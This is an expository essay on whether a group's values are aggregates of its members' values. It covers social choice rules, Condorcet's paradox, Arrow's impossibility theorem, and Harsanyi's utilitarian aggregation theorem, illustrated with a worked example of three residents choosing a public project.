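# Group Values as Aggregates of Individual Values

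## What does it mean for a group to value something?

People often say that the electorate prefers lower taxes, that a court puts precedent first, or that a company wants to grow. Such statements treat many people as if they had a single set of preferences. One natural account is that a group's values are an aggregate of its members' values, meaning the result of combining them by some rule. Economists and political scientists study such rules in social choice theory, a field that Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered in eighteenth-century France and that the economist Kenneth Arrow rebuilt on formal axioms in 1951. Philosophers have tended to start with a more basic question, whether a group can have attitudes at all and, if it can, how those attitudes relate to its members' attitudes.

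"Group value" can mean what a group prefers or judges to be good, or what is good for the group. In *What Is Group Well-Being?*, Eric Wiland (2022) imagines a manufacturing firm that fares better the more widgets it makes. The firm's directors could still vote to cut output, by mistake or on principle, much as a person can want something harmful. Philosophers dispute whether groups have a good of their own, and Wiland doubts that a crowd waiting for a Walmart to open has one. The mathematics of aggregation applies to both meanings, since a formula that combines people's preferences can also combine their levels of well-being.

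### Profiles, rules and utilities

Suppose three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have money for one public project and must choose between a park, a library and a clinic. Each resident rates all three options. Assume the ratings are on a common scale, so that a point means as much for one resident as for another.

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
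| Chloe | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Ana's favourite is the park, Ben's is the library, and Chloe's is the clinic. Ana also has the most at stake, with a seven-point gap between her best and worst projects, compared with three points for Chloe and two for Ben.

The whole table is a profile, a list with one entry for each member's values, preferences or judgments. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one value, ranking or judgment for the group. Christian List points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* that such a rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. Two committees that follow different procedures use the same rule if they would reach the same result from every possible profile. A profile can also contain less information than this table. Arrow worked with bare rankings, so Ana's entry would read "park, library, clinic", without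 the numbers.

The numbers are utilities, which represent how much a person favours each option. The standard way to assign them relies on choices among lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of those outcomes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. A banana is assigned a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The person is offered either a strawberry for certain or a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. The utility of a strawberry is the value of *s* at which they don't mind which they get. If they would trade the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, they must like bananas far more than strawberries,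 and the strawberry's utility is close to 0. Utilities measured this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the two people who first proved that the method works for anyone whose choices satisfy a few axioms of consistency.

If Ana's ratings are utilities of this kind, they determine how she would choose between gambles. She would be indifferent between getting the library for certain and a lottery with a 2/7 chance of the park and a 5/7 chance of the clinic, because (2/7 × 11) + (5/7 × 4) = 6, which is her rating of the library.

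But whoever builds the scale picks its endpoints, so its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that choosing different endpoints multiplies every rating by a positive constant and adds another constant. If we double all of Ana's ratings, they still describe the same preferences, over gambles as well as over certainties. So we can't tell from her choices alone whether her seven points amount to more than Chloe's three. That takes an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains more or less than another from a change. Arrow thought such comparisons have no meaning, but the economist John Harsanyi observes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that everyone makes them, and the residents' table is based on the assumption that they are possible.

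### Linear, additive and other rules

Write *u*₁(*x*) for the first member's utility from option *x*, *u*₂(*x*) for the second member's, and so on up to *n* members, and write *W*(*x*) for the group's score. A linear aggregate is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

With equal positive weights, this is the classical utilitarian formula, but the definition doesn't require equal weights. A rule that makes Ana a dictator by giving her a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 is also linear.

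An additive aggregate is also a sum with one term per member, but each term may be a curved function of that member's utility:

*W*(*x*) = *g*₁(*u*₁(*x*)) + *g*₂(*u*₂(*x*)) + … + *g*ₙ(*u*ₙ(*x*))

Every linear aggregate is additive, but many additive ones are not linear. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, use a curve that flattens as utility rises, such as the square root. With the square root, raising one person's utility from 1 to 4 adds one unit to the group's score (from √1 to √4). Raising another person's from 4 to 9 also adds one unit, although that person gains five points of utility and the first gains only three.

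Some rules are neither linear nor additive. The best known is maximin, a version of the principle that John Rawls defended for the basic institutions of a society. It ranks options by the position of whoever does worst under them:

*W*(*x*) = min(*u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*))

The aggregates differ in how much an extra point for Ben adds to the group's score. In a linear aggregate, this amount depends only on Ben's weight. If the terms are curved, it depends on how well off Ben already is. Under maximin, it depends on the other residents too, since his extra point adds nothing while someone else is worse off than he is.

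The rules also require different interpersonal comparisons. Harsanyi distinguishes comparing differences in utility (whether Ana would gain more from a switch than Chloe would lose) from comparing levels (whether Chloe is worse off than Ben). Utilitarians need to compare differences, while followers of maximin need to compare levels. Adding ten points to each of Chloe's ratings, for example, raises all three projects' totals by ten and leaves their order unchanged, but Chloe is no longer the worst off. Prioritarians need the most information. In List's account, they require comparable differences, comparable levels and a meaningful zero point, because shifting everyone's numbers up or down a curve can change the order of the sums.

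### Quinton's summative view

A formula gives a number or a ranking, but it doesn't explain what people mean when they call that result the group's own view. The English philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes is "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of talking about its members. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, for example, is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. This is the summative view, which holds that ascribing an attitude to a group only says something about most or all of its members.

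Quinton held that statements about a group's attitudes are summative, but that some other statements about groups are not. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal recalls two of his examples in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*. "The French middle class is thrifty" is summative, since it is true if the people in that class are thrifty. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" is not, because no single aristocrat is hierarchically arranged.

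How many members must hold the belief is less clear. Quinton allowed for "all or most or the most influential". Broncano-Berrocal notes that headline writers might well report that the British believed in leaving the European Union because 52 per cent voted for it, and that people could reasonably argue about whether 52 per cent is enough. He also describes a group of ten whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one. Two experts believe a proposition and the eight others reject it, so the group believes it by ten points to eight. This weighted sum of votes departs some way from "all or most". After such revisions, the summative view requires only that at least one member hold the belief. Opponents argue that a group can believe something that none of its members believes.

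The summative view counts only attitudes that all or most members hold, so it is narrower than the idea of an aggregate. Suppose that one forecaster gives a proposition a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their average, 0.5, is an aggregate, but neither forecaster holds that opinion. A rule that averages or adds values can likewise produce a result that no member holds. Someone who thinks of a nation's values as a weighted sum of its citizens' values is therefore not using Quinton's version, even if both views reduce a group's attitudes to those of its members.

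Most of this debate concerns belief, but it bears on values because the same choices arise for preferences. Margaret Gilbert, who rejects the summative account, adds in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that there is an analogous phenomenon of group preference.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

List argues that the two sides in such disputes are often talking about different things. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), he distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, any of which can include desires and preferences as well as beliefs.

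An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes, and it may exist only for an observer. One of List's examples is the current generation of teenagers' liking for Facebook. Members need only have attitudes of their own, or at least behave in ways that reveal them. They don't have to know one another or think of themselves as a group, and nobody has to conduct a poll. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, traders buy and sell bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the candidate has a 60 per cent chance will pay up to 60 cents. List reads the market price as the traders' aggregate degree of belief, though none of them set out to measure it. Because a collection of teenagers or traders is not a single thinker, its aggregate attitudes can be inconsistent with one another even when every member is consistent.

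A common attitude is one that all the members of a group hold and are all aware of sharing. On List's definition, every member holds the attitude, believes that every other member holds it, believes that every other member believes that the others hold it, and so on without end. For example, a banknote keeps its worth because people believe it has value and are aware that they share this belief.

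The later conditions in the series can matter as much as the first, as an old puzzle about two generals shows. Their divisions are on separate hills and will win only if both attack at once, but the generals can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general can send a plan, but he cannot know that it arrived. The second can send back a confirmation, but she cannot know that it arrived either, and no number of further messages completes the series. Both may want to attack, and each may even know that the other wants to, yet neither may be willing to do so.

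Ordinary usage also departs from Quinton on whether members must be aware of each other's attitudes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react. On the simple summative view, the department believes that eating meat is immoral, but few people would say so. An observer with access to everyone's thoughts could still report an aggregate attitude, and it seems right to say that the department has an aggregate attitude but no common one.

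A corporate attitude is an attitude that an organised group holds as an agent in its own right. List defines an agent broadly as any system that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its beliefs. He counts the United States Supreme Court, commercial companies and states as group agents, but not the people in Times Square at a given moment. Unlike that crowd, group agents are organised through structures such as boards, committees and voting procedures, which turn members' contributions into something the group acts on. A group agent must also be reasonably consistent, because otherwise there is no reason to explain its behaviour by beliefs and goals, as with a stampede, which List compares to an avalanche.

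A corporate attitude mostly requires the group's members to perform their roles. They need not share the attitude, and many need not know of it. For example, a state may act through its intelligence services on views about matters most citizens have never thought about.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Calling a group's values an aggregate can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the group's values depend on its members' values through some function. This is a form of what philosophers call supervenience, which means that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something about its members differs. The weak claim would be false of the three residents' committee if it ranked the library first on Monday and the park first on Tuesday, with every rating in the table unchanged and the same rule in force.

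The claim that a group's values are a function of its members' values rules out very little. List's encyclopedia entry gives a way to count the possible rules for a vote between two options. With three voters and no abstentions, there are 2³ = 8 possible profiles. For each profile, a rule can return the first option, the second or a tie, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. With ten voters, the number of rules has 489 digits. These rules include majority rule, dictatorship and the "inverse dictator", under whom the group always prefers the opposite of what one particular member prefers. They also include imposed rules, which return the same answer whatever anyone thinks. A constant function is still a function, so the claim would hold even for a country whose official values never responded to its citizens.

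The weak claim can also survive apparent counterexamples. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company has a dress code committee and a telephone system committee that happen to have the same members. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. It seems natural to ascribe that opinion to the dress code committee but not to the telephone committee. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates a group's opinion with what its members openly agree on, since both committees have the same members with the same opinions. A defender of the weak claim can easily reply that the committees have different rules, and that the telephone committee's rule gives no result about clothes. That this reply is so easy suggests that the weak claim commits its defenders to very little.

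The strong claim is that the function is simple and applies issue by issue, so that the group's attitude on a question depends only on the members' attitudes on that question. List calls the issue-by-issue part propositionwise supervenience. Linear aggregates satisfy it, since the library's score depends only on the ratings of the library. Additive aggregates and maximin satisfy it too, although their functions are less simple. List holds that aggregate attitudes in his sense always satisfy it once someone has chosen a rule (there is no fact about the aggregate before that). Common attitudes come close, because the only other thing they depend on is what members believe about one another's attitudes on the same question.

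A group's corporate attitude on a question often isn't determined by its members' attitudes on that same question. A court may vote on whether a contract existed and on whether the defendant broke it, and then deduce from the two results whether the defendant is liable. The court's view on liability then depends on the judges' opinions about the contract and the breach, not on their opinions about liability. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that in general each judgment of a rational group must depend on the members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions. List's later version is looser still, since it also counts contributions that are not attitudes. A member may help to determine what an organisation is committed to by carrying out one part of a plan, without having a view on the question that the plan is meant to settle.

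## Is there a group preference before a voting rule is chosen?

If we follow Arrow and keep only the rankings from the residents' table, Ana's order is park, library, clinic; Ben's is library, clinic, park; and Chloe's is clinic, library, park. The library then beats each of the other projects by two votes to one. When the points are added up instead, the park wins with 15, against 14 for the library and 12 for the clinic, because Ana cares about it so much.

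Now suppose Chloe changes her mind about her bottom two and puts the park above the library.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Chloe | Clinic | Park | Library |

Ana and Chloe prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the committee builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative. If the residents vote on two projects at a time, the project left for the last vote wins, so whoever sets the agenda can get any result. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Scholars then forgot it for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Arrow revived it (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*).

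### Nine voters, three winners

Rules can also disagree where there is no cycle at all. Take nine voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A wins under plurality voting, with four first places to C's three and B's two. In a runoff, B drops out, B's two supporters move to C, and C beats A by five votes to four. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. In pairwise votes, A would lose to both B and C. B would beat A by five votes to four and C by six to three, which makes B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a pairwise vote.

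Something similar happened in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that the Republican candidate for mayor would have won under plurality, the Progressive won under the instant runoff the city used, and the Democrat would have beaten each rival head-to-head.

Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count both choose B for the nine voters, but they can disagree in other cases, so their agreement here doesn't show that B is what the group really wants. In an example from Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), 51 voters rank A above B above C, 35 rank B above C above A, and 14 rank C above B above A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49. B wins the Borda count by 135 points to A's 102, because every voter puts B first or second while 49 of them put A last. A strict majoritarian will choose A and someone looking for a compromise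 will choose B, and the ballots don't determine which choice is right.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps these are just bad rules and a better one would settle the matter. Arrow's theorem closes off much of that hope. It covers every rule that turns the rankings of a finite group into a group ranking of three or more options. The group ranking has to be complete, so that it covers every pair, and transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, lists Arrow's four conditions:

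- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- The Pareto principle: if every member prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

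Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails because it gives no transitive ranking for the residents' cycle. The Borda count always gives a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose, as Barbaro and Kurella do, that 60 voters rank A above B above C and 40 rank B above C above A. B wins by 140 points to 120. If the 40 voters move C to the bottom, A wins by 160 points to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

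The residents' cycle shows why the conditions conflict. Call a set of members decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all of them do. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together. They both prefer the library to the clinic, so the group does too. Only Ana prefers the park to the clinic. If the group ranks the park above the clinic, she has prevailed alone against the other two. If it doesn't, it ranks the clinic at least level with the park. Since it ranks the library above the clinic, it must also rank the library above the park. Only Ben prefers the library to the park, so he has prevailed alone.

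Suppose Ana prevailed. By independence, the group's ranking of the park and the clinic depends only on how members rank those two, so she will prevail in every profile where she alone ranks the park above the clinic. This also lets her prevail on other pairs. Let Ana rank the projects park, clinic, library, while Ben and Chloe both rank them clinic, library, park. The group puts the park above the clinic because Ana does, and the clinic above the library because everyone does. It must therefore put the park above the library, although Ben and Chloe both disagree. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so Ana is a dictator.

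In general, the Pareto principle makes the whole group decisive. If a decisive set with more than one member is split in two, the same argument shows that one of the parts is decisive. Repeating this leaves a single decisive member. Each step uses transitivity and a preference profile chosen for the purpose, which universal domain allows. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as formally a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, a result it credits to D'Antoni for strict rankings and to Livson and Prokopenko in full.

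### Riker's conclusion and Mackie's reply

The American political scientist William Riker, in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), took this as a reason to reject the idea that an election reveals the will of the people. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes his thought experiment about Zeus, an omniscient observer who knows every voter's true tastes. Even Zeus could not predict the outcome without also knowing the voting method, since "the social choice depends not simply on the wills of individuals". Riker also thought that cycles were almost universal but usually went unnoticed, and that politicians could exploit them through agendas and strategic votes. He concluded that there is no popular will apart from the procedure, though he still thought elections were useful because voters can remove bad officials.

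In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie (2003) replied that cycles and manipulation are neither frequent nor harmful enough to matter. Riker had relied on calculations in which every possible ranking is equally common among voters. Mackie pointed out that this assumption makes cycles as likely as possible, and that if preferences depart even slightly from it, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. He added that common voting rules mostly give similar results when researchers apply them to real preferences.

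Later evidence supports him on cycles, at least for large electorates. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 59 countries, converting people's eleven-point ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. Todd and Volić used actual ranked ballots.

| Source | Contests | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | Parliamentary elections | 212 | 0 |
| Barbaro and Kurella | Presidential elections | 41 | 1 |
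| Todd and Volić | US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Todd and Volić | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Todd and Volić | Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
| Todd and Volić | Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The one presidential case of a cycle is Peru in 2011, and that cycle disappears when Barbaro and Kurella weight the sample to correct for under-represented voters. A clearer example is a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

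Cycles are rare because voters' rankings have a common structure. When most people see parties on a left–right scale, few of them put the middle party last. For example, among 938 respondents in the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left D66 led the conservative VVD by 15, and the VVD led the Green party by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only 50 respondents had a ranking that favoured both reversals. They ranked the Greens above the VVD and the VVD above D66, putting D66, the middle party, last.

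By contrast, about 26 per cent of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, though some of these may be ties. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots, so they look more like votes in a committee or club than national elections. Many of the groups that people say have values are about that size, and Mackie's reassurance is weaker for them.

The rarity of cycles also does not deal with the case of the nine voters, whose majority preferences contain no cycle. For that case, Mackie needs his other claim, that voting rules converge. Barbaro and Kurella found that an impressive 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. Counting first preferences agreed with the Condorcet result less often. The Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61 per cent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation and 68 per cent under plurality rules.

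Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, raises a more basic objection to Mackie. We would need to know the correct result to find out which rule best represents the voters, and we can't measure that result without already using some rule. This seems right, but it doesn't fully establish Riker's conclusion. If every rule that anyone would seriously defend puts B first, it matters little whether B was the group's favourite before anyone chose a rule. A unanimous preference is the clearest case. Riker's claim holds for profiles on which defensible rules disagree, and how many of those there are is an empirical question.

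### Toys and a child's life

Critics of Arrow's theorem have mostly attacked its independence condition. Arrow defended the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after voters have filed their rankings. He argued that officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and count what remains. Pearce answers that the dead candidate's place in the rankings may still be good evidence of how voters feel about the living candidates.

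Pearce's best-known example concerns five kindergarten children and two options, *x* and *y*. Four children prefer *x* and the fifth prefers *y*. Knowing only this, Pearce would choose *x*. Then he learns that the first four get 1,001 toys each under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, while the fifth has a fatal illness that doctors will treat only under *y*. He switches to *y* at once, although no child's ranking has changed.

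The example doesn't violate independence, which holds vacuously when there are only two options, as Pearce notes. The problem is the earlier assumption that a group decision needs only rankings. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make independence relevant by adding four more options. In each of them, one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. None of these options is available, but the children's attitudes to them show how much they have at stake between *x* and *y*. A child who would give up a toy to avoid even a tiny risk of death has little at stake, but independence forbids using that information.

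Pearce also uses Arrow's theorem to argue against its independence condition. The argument starts with an observer who knows only the members' rankings, has consistent preferences and beliefs, respects unanimous wishes and treats everyone alike. This observer satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem the observer must violate independence.

The judgement of Solomon, an example the economist Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, illustrates what such an observer would look for. Two women each want the baby. Solomon introduces a third option, cutting the baby in half, and awards the baby to the woman who ranks that option last. If the women swapped their rankings of that option, he would reverse his verdict. Independence rules out this reversal, because each woman would still prefer to have the baby herself.

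Rankings are only rough evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Pearce quotes the economist Amartya Sen's warning that many options can fall between two that someone values almost equally, while none may fall between two that they value very differently. The Borda count treats every step in a ranking as equal, so it can misjudge the strength of these preferences.

### Peitler and Schlag's rescaled sum

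Peitler and Schlag work with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries, which do reveal the size of the gaps. But *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites a proof by Kalai and Schmeidler that Arrow's impossibility still holds for such preferences when there are at least four options. Preferences over lotteries also don't provide interpersonal comparisons.

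So Peitler and Schlag also loosen the conditions. Besides independence, they identify menu independence, a condition that Arrow used without stating it. It requires that removing an available option not change the group's ranking of the rest. Sen had already questioned this condition with the example of a fruit basket. A polite guest may leave an apple if it is the last one, but take it if there is another.

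The weaker conditions rest on a notion of comparability. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each member, there is some lottery over that set which the member finds exactly as good. In other words, the option falls inside everyone's existing range and is nobody's new best or worst. Peitler and Schlag then offer two repairs:

- Keep independence, and require only that removing a comparable option from the menu makes no difference to the ranking of the rest.
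- Keep menu independence, and let preferences about options off the menu count, except preferences about comparable ones.

They also require that the group's preferences over lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group follow a strong version of the Pareto principle, and that it treat members alike. For *n* members and at least 2*n* + 4 possible options, each repair leaves exactly one rule. Give each member's worst option a utility of 0 and best option a utility of 1, place the others in between, and add up the results:

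rescaled utility of *x* = (*u*(*x*) − lowest *u*) ÷ (highest *u* − lowest *u*)

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the options on the menu under the first repair, and to all the options possible in the setting under the second. Peitler and Schlag's proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities. To fix the weights, they imagine one option for each member that is best for that member and worst for everyone else. Equal treatment makes the group indifferent among these options, which requires every member's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, to have the same weight.

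The two repairs give opposite results for the sick child. If the menu contains only *x* and *y*, the first rule gives each child a 1 for the preferred option and a 0 for the other, so *x* wins by 4 to 1, just as in a simple vote. Under the second rule, death is at the bottom of every child's scale. If losing a toy lowers a healthy child's score by 0.001, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores almost 5, so *y* wins. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule for bargaining, where people would never agree to some of the outside options, and the second for public policy. They concede that a planner free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

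Applied to the residents' original table, with the three projects as the only options, the rescaling gives this:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | about 1.95 | 1.5 |

The park has gone from first place to last. Ana's range of seven points now counts the same as Ben's range of two. If the original scale was accurate, the rescaling has removed the information that Ana has more at stake. Someone who thinks, like Arrow, that there are no such facts will think nothing has been lost. Either way, the equal weights come from a decision to treat members' ranges as equal, not from a measurement of how much each member cares.

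### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem is compatible with the weak claim that a group's values are some function of its members' values, since every rule it covers is such a function. But it shows that rankings alone don't single out the function. With three or more options, some profiles of individual rankings yield a group ranking only relative to a rule, and any rule without a dictator violates at least one of Arrow's other requirements.

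One of those requirements is transitivity, and Brandl and Brandt show what a group can gain by dropping it. In their example, 100 delegates must choose among four budgets, and majorities cycle over three of them. Suppose the delegates may also mix budgets, and each prefers whichever of two mixtures is more likely to yield the better proposal when one budget is drawn at random from each. Then exactly one rule treats the delegates alike and meets the Pareto and independence conditions. It still gives cyclical preferences, but it always finds at least one mixture that no other beats. In the example, that mixture is one-sixth of the first budget, one-sixth of the second and two-thirds of the third. As Brandl and Brandt acknowledge, the assumption about mixtures is strong for budgets, because it rules out diminishing returns to spending.

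The other way to avoid Arrow's result is to start with more information than rankings. If the residents' ratings are on a common scale, adding them gives a transitive ranking for every possible table. The sum also respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks any two projects on the ratings of those two alone. But maximin also meets these conditions. Comparable utilities therefore remove Arrow's obstacle, but they don't determine whether the group should add its members' utilities or combine them in some other way.

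## When must a group's values be a weighted sum of its members' values?

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that if the members and the group all handle risk consistently, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Adding up members' ratings is only one of the rules that escape Arrow's theorem, but a committee that meets Harsanyi's conditions is not free to choose a different kind of rule.

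### Three premises about lotteries

Harsanyi's premises concern lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

- Every member's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

Someone obeys expected utility theory if they rank lotteries by expected utility on some scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms does this. Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, are what Arrow required of a group's ranking. Independence, which is not Arrow's condition of the same name, requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. Continuity requires that if someone prefers the park to the library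 and the library to the clinic, they prefer a gamble between the park and the clinic to the library when the chance of the park is high enough, and prefer the library when that chance is low enough.

The forum post *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that the continuity axiom means no good can be infinitely more valuable than another, and that the theorem applies only where probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group need not obey the independence axiom even if its members should.

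The unanimity premise, by contrast, is very weak in the form Harsanyi used in 1955. It requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. A committee that always wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would satisfy it, so the theorem allows negative weights. To exclude them, we can require that the group find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. If the group must also strictly prefer that lottery when at least one member does and the rest find it at least as good, every weight has to be positive.

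### Why the group's utility must be linear

Each lottery has a list of expected utilities, one for each member. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, and so is the group. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. For the residents, it is some function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's expected utilities.

If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities from the two lotteries, because each member obeys expected utility theory. The group obeys it too, so its expected utility is halfway too. Therefore *f* of the average of the two lists of members' utilities equals the average of the two values of *f*. The same holds for a biased coin, with a weighted average.

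Only a function without any curves in it can do this. To see why, set the scales so that some baseline outcome has a utility of 0 for everyone, including the group. A fair coin toss between a lottery and the baseline halves every number on the list and halves the group's utility. In the same way, multiplying a whole list by any factor multiplies the group's utility by that factor. Adding two lists gives the same result as averaging them and doubling the average, so the group's utility from the combined list is the sum of its utilities from the two. We can then take the residents one at a time:

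*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *f*(*a*, 0, 0) + *f*(0, *b*, 0) + *f*(0, 0, *c*) = *a* × *f*(1, 0, 0) + *b* × *f*(0, 1, 0) + *c* × *f*(0, 0, 1)

The three values of *f* on the right are the weights. This version of the proof assumes that one member's utility can change while everyone else's stays the same. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind but didn't state it until 1992. Other proofs don't use this assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit.

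Suppose the residents find a fourth project, a playground, which Ana rates at 7.5, Ben at 3.5 and Chloe at 2.5. Each rating equals that resident's expected utility from a coin toss between the park and the clinic, so all three are indifferent between the playground and the toss. If the committee adds the ratings with equal weights, it is indifferent too, because the playground scores 13.5, halfway between the park's 15 and the clinic's 12.

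A committee that instead adds the square roots of the residents' utilities gives the park about 6.05, the clinic 6 and the playground about 6.19. If it scores a coin toss between the park and the clinic by averaging their scores, the toss gets about 6.02, so the committee prefers the playground to a gamble that every resident finds just as good. If it adds the square roots of the residents' expected utilities, the toss gets about 6.19, the same as the playground. This respects unanimity, but it ranks the toss above both the park and the clinic, which violates expected utility theory.

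Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows what people who care about equality must accept if they accept the premises. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives them both coconuts on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann and Bob each face the same even chances in both tosses, so the group must be indifferent between them. It can't prefer the first toss on the grounds that the second is certain to leave one of them with a coconut while the other gets a fruit they like. This indifference lets Gustafsson and Kowalczyk replace a benefit to two people in the same outcome with a benefit to each in separate outcomes, which is how the proof arrives at a sum.

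The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* argues that premises that look harmless individually combine into a very demanding one. It illustrates this with a travel agency that sells lotteries between holidays. Suppose the value of a holiday depends only on its distance and length, and we define a lottery's distance and length as the averages for its holidays. By the same mathematics, value must then be linear in distance, so the ten-thousandth kilometre must matter as much as the first.

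That conclusion is absurd, and I think it is fairly clear where the argument goes wrong.

A traveller can prefer a certain trip of 5,000 kilometres to an even chance of 10,000 or none, so a lottery's average distance doesn't determine how much the traveller values it. Its average utility does. Ana is indifferent between a project she rates at 7.5 and a gamble with an expected utility of 7.5, because her utility scale is based on her choices among gambles. The holiday example therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the theorem depends heavily on measuring members' values this way.

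### What the weights decide

With equal weights on the original ratings, the committee builds the park. Other weights satisfy the theorem just as well:

| Weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| ½, 1, 1 | 9.5 | 11 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 18 | 23 | 24 |

If Ben and Chloe each have a weight of 1, the library overtakes the park once Ana's weight falls below 0.8. Weights of 4, 1 and 9 produce a three-way tie at 56 points, and small changes to those weights can put the projects in any order. So the theorem doesn't exclude any ranking of these three projects for these residents. The general reason, given by Peitler and Schlag, is that if members' preferences are diverse enough, any preferences over the menu that obey expected utility theory will match some linear combination of the members' utilities.

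The theorem starts to rule out choices when there are more options. Suppose someone proposes a bandstand, which Ana rates at 8, Ben at 3.5 and Chloe at 1.5. No other project is unanimously better, since Ben and Chloe prefer the bandstand to the park, and Ana prefers it to the library and the clinic. But all three would rather toss a coin between the park and the library than have the bandstand. Whatever positive weights the committee uses, the average score of the park and the library is therefore higher than the bandstand's score. At least one of them must beat the bandstand, so the committee can never choose it.

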